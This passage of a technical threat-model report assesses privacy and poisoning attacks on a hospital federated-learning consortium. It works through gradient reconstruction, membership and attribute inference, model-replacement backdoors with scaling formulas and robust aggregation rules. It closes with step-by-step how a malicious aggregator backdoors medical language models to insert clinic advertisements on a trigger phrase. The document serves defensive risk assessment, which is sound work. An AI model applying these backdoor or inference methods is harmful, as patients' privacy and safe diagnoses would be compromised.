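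The hospitals can easily compute cryptographic hashes of the models they received and compare them directly, without going through the aggregator. This would be hard to organise across a million phones. The comparison can expose MedLeak, the zero-gradient attack and the label attack, and needs no statistical threshold because any difference between the hashes is enough. It can't expose an aggregator that sends everyone the same altered model, so each hospital still has to inspect the architecture and test the model on its own scans.

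### A site that poisons in order to spy

A malicious hospital can influence, but not choose, the weights that the other hospitals train on. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this attacker a "maliciously curious client". Like a curious site, it tries to reconstruct images from the average update, which secure aggregation doesn't hide from it. It also sends back harmful updates, such as its own gradient with the signs reversed, to keep the shared model poorly trained, because updates from a poorly trained model usually reveal more about the data.

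The attacker knows the model, the number of sites and the batch size, and works alone. Wilson's passive attack assumes that each round has few participants and that the attacker can guess the total number of images. Both assumptions suit a consortium of six hospitals that publishes its patient counts. Wilson's reconstructions stayed clear when the update combined eight participants' images, but with sixteen participants only some of the images were reconstructed well.

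Yue and colleagues tested ten sites on small images of digits and clothing, with batches of 100 and five local steps. Reversing the signs generally gave the attacker its best reconstructions, but it also cut the model's accuracy on digits from 81% to 48%. A consortium would notice the drop, though it might suspect bad data before an attack.

More surprisingly, several robust aggregation rules, which are meant as defences, made reconstruction easier even for an attacker that sent no harmful updates. These rules limit the influence of outlying updates, often by discarding some of them. The average then mixes fewer hospitals' data, which makes it easier to invert. Krum, for example, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, so the change in the shared model is a single hospital's update.

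Adding more noise for differential privacy also improved the reconstructed images in the first 20 rounds, apparently because it slowed the model's learning. In later rounds, the strongest noise did protect the images. Overall, Yue and colleagues report that a badly chosen defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10–15%.

Without any defence, the attack's root-mean-square error on digits was at best about 0.29, nearly a third of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A 15% improvement would lower it to about 0.25, which would still mean a poor picture by the standards of a chest X-ray. Not every defence backfired, since taking the median of the updates made reconstruction harder when the attacker reversed its signs on the clothing pictures. The accompanying theorem gives only an upper limit on the attacker's error, so the evidence that defences can help the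 attacker comes from these experiments. They are a good reason to test a defence against a listening hospital as well as a poisoning one, but not to abandon it.

### How plausible each adversary is

All these attacks took place in simulations, so the likelihoods below are judgements about opportunity and motive.

A hospital in a contract-bound consortium is unlikely to act as a malicious aggregator. Altering a model, unlike reading updates, leaves evidence on other hospitals' computers. If each hospital archives the models it receives, investigators can later find the altered one and use the contract to identify who is responsible. A member that poisons training to spy also risks expulsion and damages a model it presumably wants to use. A hospital is more likely to quietly subtract successive models from one another, which breaks no rule of the protocol.

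**An intruder on the aggregation server** deserves more weight. Yue and colleagues consider a fully compromised server too strong an assumption in many cases, because servers usually run in controlled environments. But *ARES* (2026), which describes another attack that alters only the model's weights, points out that a temporary breach is enough. MedLeak needs only one training round and a few seconds of computing. The 2026 flaws in federated learning software make a brief breach plausible, and contracts don't deter outsiders.

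Clinical system designs have started to include this adversary. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) adds proofs and signed messages to constrain a misbehaving server, but it assumes that the initial key exchange is honest. Those measures cover the keys and the list of participating sites, and don't establish that the model is safe to train on.

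**A commercial coordinator** has the most to lose if an attack is discovered, and is probably the most able to carry one out. If it supplies the server, the training program and the software that checks incoming models, it can turn off the checks or change the training objective, as in *FedCVESA*. A deliberate attack by the company seems unlikely, but a rogue employee or someone who broke into its software release process could do the same. The hospitals can reduce this risk by having someone else review the training code and by checking models with software the coordinator doesn't control.

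The estimate for the six hospitals depends mainly on which models and code their computers will run. If the computers run whatever arrives, the threat model should assume that one malicious round could expose near-perfect copies of hundreds of scans from a chosen hospital, even under secure aggregation. If the hospitals fix the architecture and training code in advance, compare hashes every round and test each model before training, the known attacks become much harder to hide. An attacker could still design an attack to evade those checks, and the hospitals should record that risk separately.

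## Estimating what the published model reveals about patients

An insurer that downloads the finished X-ray model, or queries it through a website, has to work from the model's scores instead of updates. Membership inference exploits models' tendency to give higher scores to the correct answers for records they trained on.

### Two hypotheses about one scan

Suppose the insurer holds a customer's chest X-ray, knows that it shows pneumonia, and wants to find out whether the hospitals trained the model on it. A high pneumonia score doesn't prove that they did, because some scans are so clear that any decent model scores them highly.

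Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, solved this problem by working out what each hypothesis predicts for the individual record. Their likelihood-ratio attack has five steps:

1. The attacker trains many comparison models, which researchers call shadow models, on random selections of similar records. Half of them also train on the target scan.
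2. The attacker runs the scan through every comparison model and notes the score $p$ for the correct answer.
3. The attacker converts each score to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This spreads out scores near 0 and 1, so that they roughly follow a bell curve.
4. The attacker fits one bell curve to the models that trained on the scan and another to the models that did not.
5. The attacker queries the published model and compares the heights of the two curves at the score it returns.

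$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, "in" refers to the models trained on the scan, and "out" refers to the others. The attacker declares the patient a member if $\Lambda$ exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the comparison models have an average $\phi$ of 4 when trained with the scan and 2 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the published model gives pneumonia a score of 0.97, $\phi$ is 3.48 and the ratio is 2.6, which is weak evidence. A score of 0.99 raises the ratio to 24. For a textbook case of pneumonia, the two curves might almost coincide, and then even a score of 0.99 would give a ratio near 1.

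### What the attacker must already hold

An attacker needs the patient's record, its correct label, the model's scores, a supply of similar records and a modest amount of computing power. Carlini and colleagues used 256 comparison models in most of their tests, but found little benefit beyond 64. Their small image models took six minutes each to train, so training 256 in sequence would take about 26 hours. The attacker can reuse the same models for many target records.

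The attacker can also train the comparison models in advance, without the target records. This version detected at most 20% fewer members than training with those records, when the attacker accepted mislabelling one in every thousand non-members as a member. The similar records don't have to overlap with the hospitals' records, but the attack is weaker if they come from a different kind of source. The attacker needs only a rough guess at the model's design.

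The patient's scan is harder to get, but an attacker may not need the exact one used in training. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's past records also shifts a model's predictions on that patient's later records, including some made after the patient's health had changed. The study focuses on future misdiagnosis, but the same shift might help an attacker who holds a newer scan infer whether the patient's earlier records were used in training.

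### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first can expose anyone with confidence.

A real attack can have the same defect. The simplest membership attack labels a record as a member of the training set if the model's error on it is small. Against a model that classifies everyday pictures, this attack was right about 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. Yet it was right only 48% of the time on the 1% of pictures with the smallest errors, where its guesses should have been most reliable.

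Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate, the share of members an attack detects, at a low false-positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple attack detected no members of that training set and the likelihood-ratio attack detected 8.4%. Many papers also give the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. Because the AUC is also an average, it can be close to 0.5 even when an attack reliably identifies a few patients.

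*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) audited diagnostic models patient by patient. According to its abstract, attacks on some patients were near-perfect even where the overall result was close to guessing. Larger models exposed more patients, and under-represented groups were more exposed. The attacks failed for a large proportion of patients, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML, 2026).

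Askari and Golnari (2026) give figures for chest X-rays in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They trained small classifiers on top of existing image models, which they left unchanged. Each of 200 classifiers trained on a random half of 10,500 patients, so every patient was a member of exactly 100 training sets. The diagnostic AUC in the table measures how well the classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones.

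| Image model and classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Members detected at 0.1% false positives | Patients with an attack AUC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, simple classifier | 0.733 | 0.5% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO, simple classifier | 0.772 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, larger classifier, 5 passes over the data | 0.770 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| RAD-DINO, larger classifier, 30 passes | 0.766 | 12.4% | 59.6% |

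With RAD-DINO, the extra 25 passes made the attack about five times as effective and did not improve diagnosis. A consortium could avoid that exposure by stopping earlier or using the simple classifier. Patients with many findings, or rare ones, tended to be easier to detect. Detection depended very little on how clearly the image model captured a patient's age, sex or race. This is consistent with the finding about under-represented groups, since a small group can be exposed because few patients share its features.

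The last column probably overstates the risk to a typical patient, because it scores each person by their most exposed X-ray, and some people had several. RAD-DINO had already been trained on images from this collection. Askari and Golnari attacked only the small classifiers, and a consortium that trains the whole model could leak more or less.

### Thirty true accusations and ten false ones

Detection rates don't tell an attacker how far to trust an accusation. That also depends on how many of the candidates are members:

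$$\text{share correct} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of candidates who are members, $T$ the true-positive rate and $F$ the false-positive rate.

Suppose an attacker has X-rays of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training data. An attack that detects 30% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate finds 30 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,900, or about 10 people. Three quarters of the 40 people flagged are members, and the attack misses the other 70 members. If only 10 of the 10,000 were members, the same attack would flag 3 members and about 10 non-members.

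If the rates from the chest X-ray table replace the 30%, still with 100 members, an attacker would make about 12 true and 10 false accusations for the most exposed classifier. For the least exposed, the attacker would make about one true accusation for every 20 false ones.

An insurer interested in a single customer can use the same formula, with $\pi$ as its prior belief that the customer took part. A positive result raises a prior of 1% to 75%, and a prior of 50% to 99.7%.

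These calculations assume that the attacker can keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) that earlier evaluations often set the threshold using the target model's own training data, which a real attacker wouldn't have. When they set it using comparison models instead, the false-positive rate drifted from its target. If it rose to 0.5% in the example, the 30 true accusations would come with about 50 false ones.

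They also found that ordinary measures against overfitting made the attack much weaker, and that starting from a pretrained model weakened it further. The records the attack singled out at very low false-positive rates varied considerably between training runs. Their data were everyday pictures, traffic signs and purchases. Starting from a pretrained image model does not guarantee protection for a hospital, since the most exposed chest X-ray classifier also started from one.

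### When membership amounts to a diagnosis

A successful attack on a general chest X-ray model reveals that someone had an X-ray at one of six hospitals. The attacker learns little from this, because they already hold the X-ray. If the six hospitals had trained a model only on patients with HIV, the same result would reveal that the person has HIV, which the X-ray itself may not show.

Knolle and colleagues describe a published model that predicts from routine blood tests whether a cancer immunotherapy will work. Everyone in its training data had cancer, so an employer with an employee's routine blood test result could in principle use the model to learn that the employee had cancer.

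The threat model should record who was eligible for the study and how much of that an outsider could find out. A model trained on everyone who visited one specialist clinic may be as revealing as a model for one disease. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) describes an attack that identifies which groups of patients a clinical predictor was trained on. A group may be a small study, a rare cancer subtype or a single institution, so identifying it makes a later claim that a particular person was in the training data more informative.

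### Prompting a model of health records

Some medical models generate patient records instead of scoring them. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested one such model, EHRMamba2, in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. It generates a continuation from the start of a patient's record, which is given as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, so the team could check its output against the real patients' records.

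The tests assumed a hypothetical attacker who knew nothing about the patient, knew only basic facts such as age, or knew the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record. The team removed codes directly related to a sensitive condition from the prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of them.

| Sensitive diagnosis | Patients who have it | Flagged from age alone | Flagged from 50 codes | Correct flags | Affected patients found |
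|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

A correct flag doesn't prove that the model memorised anyone. One patient's prompt included a very low count of a type of immune cell, which might also lead a doctor to suspect HIV. Tonekaboni and colleagues were more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model generated alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. But falls can be a sign of heavy drinking, so this example is ambiguous too.

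To distinguish memorisation from medical reasoning, the team changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may have memorised it from that patient's record. In the two cases the paper illustrates, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned general patterns. A more direct test would give the same prompt to a model trained without that patient's data, as the likelihood-ratio attack does.

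The membership test found no statistically significant difference between 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data. It used up to 1,024 codes from each record, but no comparison models and no separate threshold for each patient. The result is therefore good evidence against easy, widespread leaks, but much weaker evidence about the most exposed patients.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's authors, argues that an attacker who needs the dates and values of a dozen of a patient's lab tests poses very little risk, because anyone who already has that much of the record has little reason to attack a model for more. *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, from MIT News, reports this argument and also reports 747 large breaches of US health data in 24 months. Those breaches give attackers an easier source of data than any model, but they also put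 partial records into circulation.

The argument works well for an adversary who knows nothing about the patient, but it is less convincing for an insurer that has paid for years of blood tests and has never seen the psychiatric notes. A psychiatric diagnosis could be worth more to that insurer than everything already in its file. The threat model should therefore list which facts each adversary holds and which valuable ones they lack.

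### Filling in one missing fact

An insurer like that would be attempting attribute inference, which *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) classes as a stronger attack than membership inference because it recovers part of a record. If the model predicts a number, the attacker can try each possible value of the missing entry and keep the one whose prediction is closest to the known outcome.

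Suppose a linear model predicts how many days a patient stays in hospital, and HIV adds three days to its prediction. An insurer has the rest of a customer's record, from which the model predicts 5 days without HIV and 8 with it. The customer stayed for 7.6 days, which is closer to 8, so the insurer concludes that they have HIV.

Diana, Marfoq and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often this works for a yes-or-no attribute in linear regression:

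$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \frac{4E}{\theta_s^2}$$

where $E$ is the model's mean squared error on the records under attack and $\theta_s$ is the weight on the sensitive attribute. With an error of 0.5 and a weight of 3, the attack is right for at least 78% of patients. With an error of 2.25 or more, the formula guarantees nothing.

Smaller errors raise this limit, so the aggregator benefits if it can work out a model fitted to one hospital's patients, as an earlier section described. An outsider has only the shared model. In an experiment with US income data, four participants trained a neural network and the attacker inferred people's gender. Using a model fitted to one participant's data could raise the attacker's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points over using the shared model.

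The insurer could make the same inference about a customer who had never visited any of the hospitals, if the link between HIV and longer stays also holds for that customer. Leaving one patient out of the training data would do little to prevent this inference. To measure how much the training itself leaks, a hospital should compare the attack's accuracy on patients in the training data with its accuracy on similar patients outside it.

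### Copies from a generative model

Extraction recovers a whole training record, and the attacker may not need to have any of it beforehand. The attacker can generate thousands of records or images, then use membership inference to pick out likely copies of training data. Carlini and colleagues stress that this requires very few false positives, because otherwise the attacker collects many records of patients who don't exist.

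The team that tested EHRMamba2 gave it prompts from the records of about 3,000 training patients. They sampled hundreds of continuations for each prompt and measured how far these were from the real record in the meaning and timing of the codes. Longer prompts brought the output closer to the real record. But the closest matches were short runs of routine laboratory tests, usually with normal results. The model also generated rare codes less often than they occurred in the data, so these outputs would tell an attacker little about a patient.

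Image generators can be riskier. Askari and Golnari cite work by Dar and colleagues (2025) showing that diffusion models memorise patients' images, and note that memorisation in medical generators depends on how rare and distinctive an example is. A scan of an unusual deformity is therefore more likely to reappear and easier to recognise.

*Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) tests whether a known scan was in a diffusion model's training data. Such attacks measure how accurately the model reconstructs the scan, since it should do better on scans it trained on. Some scans are easy to reconstruct even if the model didn't train on them, so the method corrects for difficulty and compares only certain levels of detail. On several medical image datasets, it outperformed earlier attacks.

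The six hospitals' classifier returns only scores, so nobody can get a scan just by querying it. If the hospitals also released a generator of synthetic X-rays, they would need a separate entry for extraction. They could test for copies by comparing the generated images with the training scans and with scans held out of training. Images much closer to a training scan than to any held-out scan would merit a radiologist's review.

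### What insiders can add

Another hospital in the federation already has much of what an outsider must collect. It has labelled X-rays from similar patients, the exact model design and the training settings, so its comparison models would closely match the published one. It may also hold old scans of people who have since gone elsewhere. If the federation trains a model for HIV patients, a hospital could test whether a former patient is now among them.

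Bai and colleagues divide attacks on federations into those that use the exchanged updates and those that track how the model's output on a record changes during training. A participating hospital can carry out the second kind using the successive shared models. A malicious hospital can also alter its own updates to make membership easier to detect.

The aggregator can do even better if it sees individual updates. Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, simulated this with four centres training a model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. The aggregator computes the gradient a patient's scans would produce and measures how closely it aligns with one centre's update. It then repeats the measurement with the other centres' updates, which show how much alignment to expect from a centre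 that didn't train on those scans. This means the aggregator doesn't have to train comparison models.

The attack reached an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, although gradient inversion on the same system recovered only coarse anatomy. A hospital that tested only for reconstruction would have missed the more serious leak. The aggregator in this test held the original MRI and CT scans, so the result is an upper limit.

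With secure aggregation, the AUC fell to between 0.23 and 0.56, which Raggio and colleagues describe as near random. However, 0.23 is not quite near random, because an attacker who reversed the ranking would score 0.77. With so few patients, this value may be due to chance, but the test is worth repeating. The candidates in the new test should include non-members from the same hospital, since scans from different machines may be easy to tell apart for reasons unrelated to membership.

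### Testing before release

In *FPLIER*, Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues (2026) build a membership test into a federated model of gene activity. Each hospital keeps some patients out of training and doesn't reveal which ones. After training, the hospital checks whether the model reconstructs the training patients more accurately than the others, and alerts the server if the difference is too large.

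The risk in this model depends on how many independent patterns the training data contain. Suppose the data cover three genes and two patients, one with only the first gene active and the other with only the second. A model built from those patients can't reconstruct someone in whom only the third gene is active, so a poor reconstruction reveals that this person wasn't in the training data. Adding a public sample with the third gene active removes that clue. In simulated federations, enough public data made the attack little better than guessing, both on the statistics exchanged during training and on the released model. This explanation is specific to this kind of model, so an X-ray consortium can't assume that public scans would protect it equally well.

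Each hospital can run a test on its held-back patients with little computation, but the result is an average across patients. TUM (2026), the Munich university where Knolle works, reports that the research team wants developers to assess the risk for individual patients before releasing a model. For the six hospitals, that could mean repeating the whole federated training 64 times or more to get the comparison models. They could reduce the computation by training only a small classifier on a fixed image model, as Askari and Golnari did, which might also reduce the leak.

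## Estimating how far one hospital can corrupt the shared model

Each hospital's update changes a model that will later read scans at every other hospital. A previous section described a site that sends harmful updates to steal data. A harmful update can also damage the model itself, and such an update can have three causes.

| Cause | Example | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|
| An honest site with bad data | An export error swaps the labels "pneumonia" and "healthy" | Nobody is steering the error, and the site's own test results may reveal it |
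| A poisoned dataset | An insider relabels 300 scans | The update can only contain what normal training on those scans produces |
| A crafted update | An intruder replaces the program's output with chosen numbers | Only the aggregator's checks |

The aggregator can't reliably tell an honest mistake from a poisoned dataset, because in both cases the hospital runs the agreed program correctly and sends the result. Checking the labels doesn't always help. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) describes "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker changes the records slightly and leaves every label correct. An attacker needs access to the image archive to poison a dataset but needs control of the training computer to craft an update, so the threat model should list the two attacks separately.

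### General damage and backdoors

General damage makes the model worse for many patients, and overall accuracy can understate the harm. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* simulated 20 institutions on synthetic data in which about 30% of cases belonged to the class the model should detect. Five institutions reversed and doubled their updates. Accuracy fell from 84% to 68%, but a model that detected none of those cases would still have scored about 70%. The F1 score for the smaller class, which is 1 when a model finds every case without false alarms, fell from 0.72 to 0.03. If those cases were patients with pneumonia, the model would miss nearly all of them.

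A backdoor harms only patients whose scans contain the trigger. In the example from the first section, a patient whose scan has the white square could go home with untreated pneumonia. The hospital's usual tests would not reveal the backdoor, because none of the test scans has the square.

### One attacker in one round

An attacker who can craft an update can cancel out the effect of averaging. Suppose six hospitals have equal numbers of records and training is nearly finished, so the five honest hospitals all return a weight of 0.50 unchanged. To make the shared weight 0.90, the attacker sends

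$$w_{\text{sent}} = w_t + \frac{n}{n_a}\,(w^{*} - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current weight, $w^{*}$ is the weight the attacker wants, and $n_a/n$ is the attacker's share of the records. That gives 0.50 + 6 × 0.40 = 2.90, and the average of 2.90 and five values of 0.50 is 0.90. One phone among 1,000 would have to send 400.5, which is much easier to notice.

A hospital can make its update look less extreme by overstating its record count. If six hospitals each have 1,000 records and the attacker reports 5,000, its share of the total rises from a sixth to a half, so it needs to send an update of only 1.30. The consortium should compare reported record counts with those each hospital declared when it joined.

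*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this attack, called model replacement. In tests on everyday pictures and word prediction, a single attacker taking part in a single round gave the model a backdoor that worked 100% of the time. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that federated learning in production is more robust than earlier work had suggested, and that simple defences that need little computation are effective.

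### The 2026 measurement study

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, tested that reassurance with six backdoor attacks on images, text and tables. They simulated 100 clients, of which between 1% and 10% were malicious. Each round, the server picked 10 clients at random and combined their updates by plain averaging, with no defences. In the "ideal" version, clients had similar data, equal computing power and reliable connections. In the "practical" version, all three varied between clients.

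Many papers report only how often the backdoor works after the last round. Chen and colleagues instead average its success rate over the last 10% of rounds and report the standard deviation. Suppose a backdoor works 20%, 90%, 10%, 80% and 100% of the time in the last five of 50 rounds. The usual score would be 100%, but the average is 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. They also report the model's accuracy on normal inputs over the same rounds, because a large drop could give the attack away.

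Several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets under ideal conditions. Under practical conditions, results varied widely between attacks and datasets, and adding malicious clients did not always help the attacker. One attack on shopping records reached a high success rate only at a setting where normal accuracy collapsed, but several attacks on pictures and text still worked well.

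One of the datasets contains 67,330 hospital discharge records from Texas. Three of the four attacks tested on it did poorly, but the fourth, EdgeCase, worked consistently and reduced normal accuracy only slightly. EdgeCase targets unusual inputs that rarely appear in training or test data. In a hospital, these could be patients with rare combinations of conditions.

The attackers in the study could not scale up their updates, because Chen and colleagues found that scaling visibly harms normal accuracy. Model replacement depends on scaling, so its weak results in some of these tests are unsurprising. A hospital in a group of six needs to scale its update much less than a phone does.

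### Ten hospitals that never miss a round

The study's argument against persistent attacks depends on the server selecting clients at random. If the server picks 10% of clients each round, the chance that it picks a given client in five specified consecutive rounds is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, but the chance is 1 in a federation of ten hospitals that all take part in every round.

| One compromised participant | 100 clients, 10 picked per round | 10 hospitals, all taking part |
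|---|---|---|
| Share of the average when present | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of taking part in five given rounds running | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Rounds joined out of 500 | About 50 | 500 |

Assuming equal amounts of data, the compromised hospital has no more influence in a single round than the compromised client, but it has ten times as many opportunities to poison the model. As the first section noted, backdoors tend to fade without regular participation. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) reports that repeated poisoned updates embed a backdoor gradually. A hospital can renew its backdoor in every round, including the last, after which there is no more honest training to erase it.

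Even with 100 clients, the figure of 0.00001 applies only to a lone attacker. If ten clients work together, at least one takes part in about 67% of rounds, and the chance that five given rounds all include at least one of them is about 13%. Chen and colleagues also calculate how many clients an attacker must control to have at least four in a round with 99% probability. Their answer, 71 out of 100, would be correct if the server could pick the same client twice in a round. It can't, so the correct number is 69. In the ten-hospital federation, four compromised hospitals would be enough.

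The study's reassuring result about rare participation therefore doesn't apply to hospitals. One malicious hospital in a federation of six is also 17% of the clients, more than the highest malicious share the study tested. The finding that uneven data makes attacks less reliable may still apply, since hospitals treat different patients. But the study changed data, devices and connections together, so it doesn't show how much protection uneven data provides alone.

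The scoring method is still useful. A consortium could simulate training with every hospital joining every round, poison one site at a time, and report the backdoor's average success, how much it varies and how much normal accuracy falls.

### Experiments on medical data

Raggio and colleagues ran a test much closer to a hospital federation, using the model that turns brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans. All four centres joined all 20 rounds. They poisoned one centre at a time by blending its scans with 10%, 50% or 100% random noise, then tested the model at a fifth hospital that had not taken part.

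The table gives the average error at that fifth hospital in Hounsfield units, the CT brightness scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. With no poisoning, the error was 107.1 under plain averaging and 108.6 when the aggregator took the median.

| Poisoned centre and its share of patients | Averaging, 10% noise | Averaging, 50% | Averaging, 100% | Median, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 19% | 110.9 | 121.6 | 192.3 | 115.2 |
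| B, 18% | 103.5 | 117.3 | 222.8 | 111.4 |
| C, 27% | 119.0 | 180.4 | 623.7 | 124.3 |
| D, 37% | 120.5 | 207.0 | 787.0 | 130.6 |

Under averaging, a centre with only 18% of the patients doubled the error at a hospital outside the federation. Using the median instead removed most of the damage, but when centre D trained on pure noise, the error at centre C stayed almost 30 units above its normal level.

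Anyone looking at the images would notice the worst failures. But at 10% noise, the change at the fifth hospital was close to the normal variation between patients, and in one case the error fell. Raggio and colleagues warn that noise this weak may look like ordinary differences between scanners, so an attacker could choose to stay at that level. Doctors use synthetic CT scans to calculate radiotherapy doses, and routine checks mainly assess whether the anatomy looks plausible. A small, consistent error in brightness could therefore pass these checks and lead to a wrong dose.

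The test covers bad data and poisoned datasets but not crafted updates or backdoors, so a skilled intruder could probably do more harm than the table shows.

Alruwaili and Moulahi tested more types of attack on a much smaller scale. They divided 397 breast cancer records among ten simulated clients, two of them malicious, and all ten clients took part in ten rounds. Their defence screens out suspicious updates and then combines the rest with a robust rule.

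| Attack | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | |
| Changed labels | 82% | 92.8% |
| Corrupted updates | 75% | 91.3% |
| Backdoor | 84% | 93.1% |

The test set had 86 patients, so changing the labels caused about ten extra errors. The backdoor lowered normal accuracy by ten points, which a consortium would probably notice. The paper also gives success rates for the attacks, but Alruwaili and Moulahi write that these "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values", and they call the detection scores "expected". Neither the success rates nor the detection scores should be treated as measurements in a threat model, and their inclusion in the paper also weakens confidence in the accuracy figures.

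Some papers on attacks against federated medical models study a different threat. In *Secure yet fragile*, Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026) trained image models across five clients and made tiny changes to the scans the models had to classify. This attack requires access to each scan at the time of diagnosis, whereas a backdoor is already in the model and the trigger is enough to activate it.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

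A robust aggregation rule limits how far one extreme update can move the shared model. Suppose six hospitals of equal size send these changes for one weight. Hospital 5 treats only children, and hospital 6 is malicious.

| Hospital | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (children's) | 6 (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.50 | −2.00 |

The five honest hospitals average 0.20. Including the attacker, plain averaging gives −0.17, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

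- The median is the middle value. With six hospitals it is halfway between the two middle values, 0.11 and 0.13, which gives 0.12.
- The trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Without −2.00 and 0.50, the average is 0.125.
- Krum selects one hospital's entire update, the one closest to its neighbours. To allow for one attacker among six, it adds up each update's squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. Hospital 3 has the lowest total, 0.02² + 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0022, so the result is 0.13.

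All three rules block the attack, but they also discard the children's hospital's value. That hospital could have sent 5.00 instead of 0.50 without changing any of the results. The rules discard its value even when nobody attacks. Without hospital 6, the average is 0.20, while the median is 0.13, the trimmed mean is 0.133 and Krum selects 0.11. If this happens for many weights in every round, the model may learn little about children, even though learning from different kinds of patients is a main reason to train across hospitals.

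The median and trimmed mean work on each weight separately, so the children's hospital may still influence weights where its values are less unusual. Krum ignores every hospital except the one it selects. The standard median also counts every hospital equally, whatever its size. In Raggio and colleagues' federation, with no attack, switching from averaging to the median raised the error at centre D, the largest, from 69.4 to 74.1. The rise was within the normal variation between patients, and the error at centre B fell by about ten.

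Small federations can't tolerate many attackers. Krum needs at least five sites to guard against one attacker and seven to guard against two, so it was unsuitable for Raggio and colleagues' four centres. A federation of six hospitals could guard against two attackers by discarding the two highest and two lowest values, but the average of the remaining two is the median.

An attacker can also avoid sending extreme values. Chen and colleagues describe an attack called LIE, in which the attacker estimates the normal spread of honest updates and stays within it. These small changes can disrupt training despite Krum or trimming. The rules also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Of the 14 federated learning platforms and simulators that Chen and colleagues list, 11 offer no protection against poisoning, so a consortium should check what protection its software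 provides.

If an aggregation rule keeps discarding the same hospital's updates, the consortium should find out why before calling that hospital an attacker. It should also test the model separately on each hospital's patients, since a good overall score can hide poor results for one group, such as children.

### A backdoor from the aggregator

Robust rules offer no protection against a malicious aggregator, because the aggregator runs them and can alter the result afterwards. Zhu, Dai and colleagues demonstrated this in *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) on language models that answer medical questions. When a patient adds "Can you suggest a clinic?", the altered model inserts an advertisement for a particular clinic into its medical advice.

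The aggregator has no patient data, so it works as follows:

1. In every fifth round, it analyses the updates to recover many of the words in the training records, without their order.
2. It gives these words to another language model, which writes realistic medical questions and answers, some of them with the advertisement.
3. After the last round, it trains the shared model on these examples and sends out the result as the final model.

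The server plants the backdoor at the end of training because honest updates would weaken one planted earlier. Under the definitions used here, this server is malicious because it doesn't release the average it was supposed to compute, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as following the protocol.

The table shows results for one model trained by four clients on one medical dataset. Another language model scored the answers to normal questions out of 10.

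| Examples used to plant the backdoor | Normal answers | Advertisement appears |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 7.69 | |
| Invented by a language model | 4.67 | 93% |
| Taken from a different public medical dataset | 5.75 | 32% |
| Rebuilt from the clients' updates | 7.41 | 95% |

The privacy leak therefore makes the backdoor harder to notice. With invented examples, the advertisement appeared almost as often, but normal answers became so much worse that a hospital would probably notice. In a less uniform test, with six clients divided among three medical datasets, the advertisement appeared in 85% to 100% of triggered answers, depending on the model and training method.

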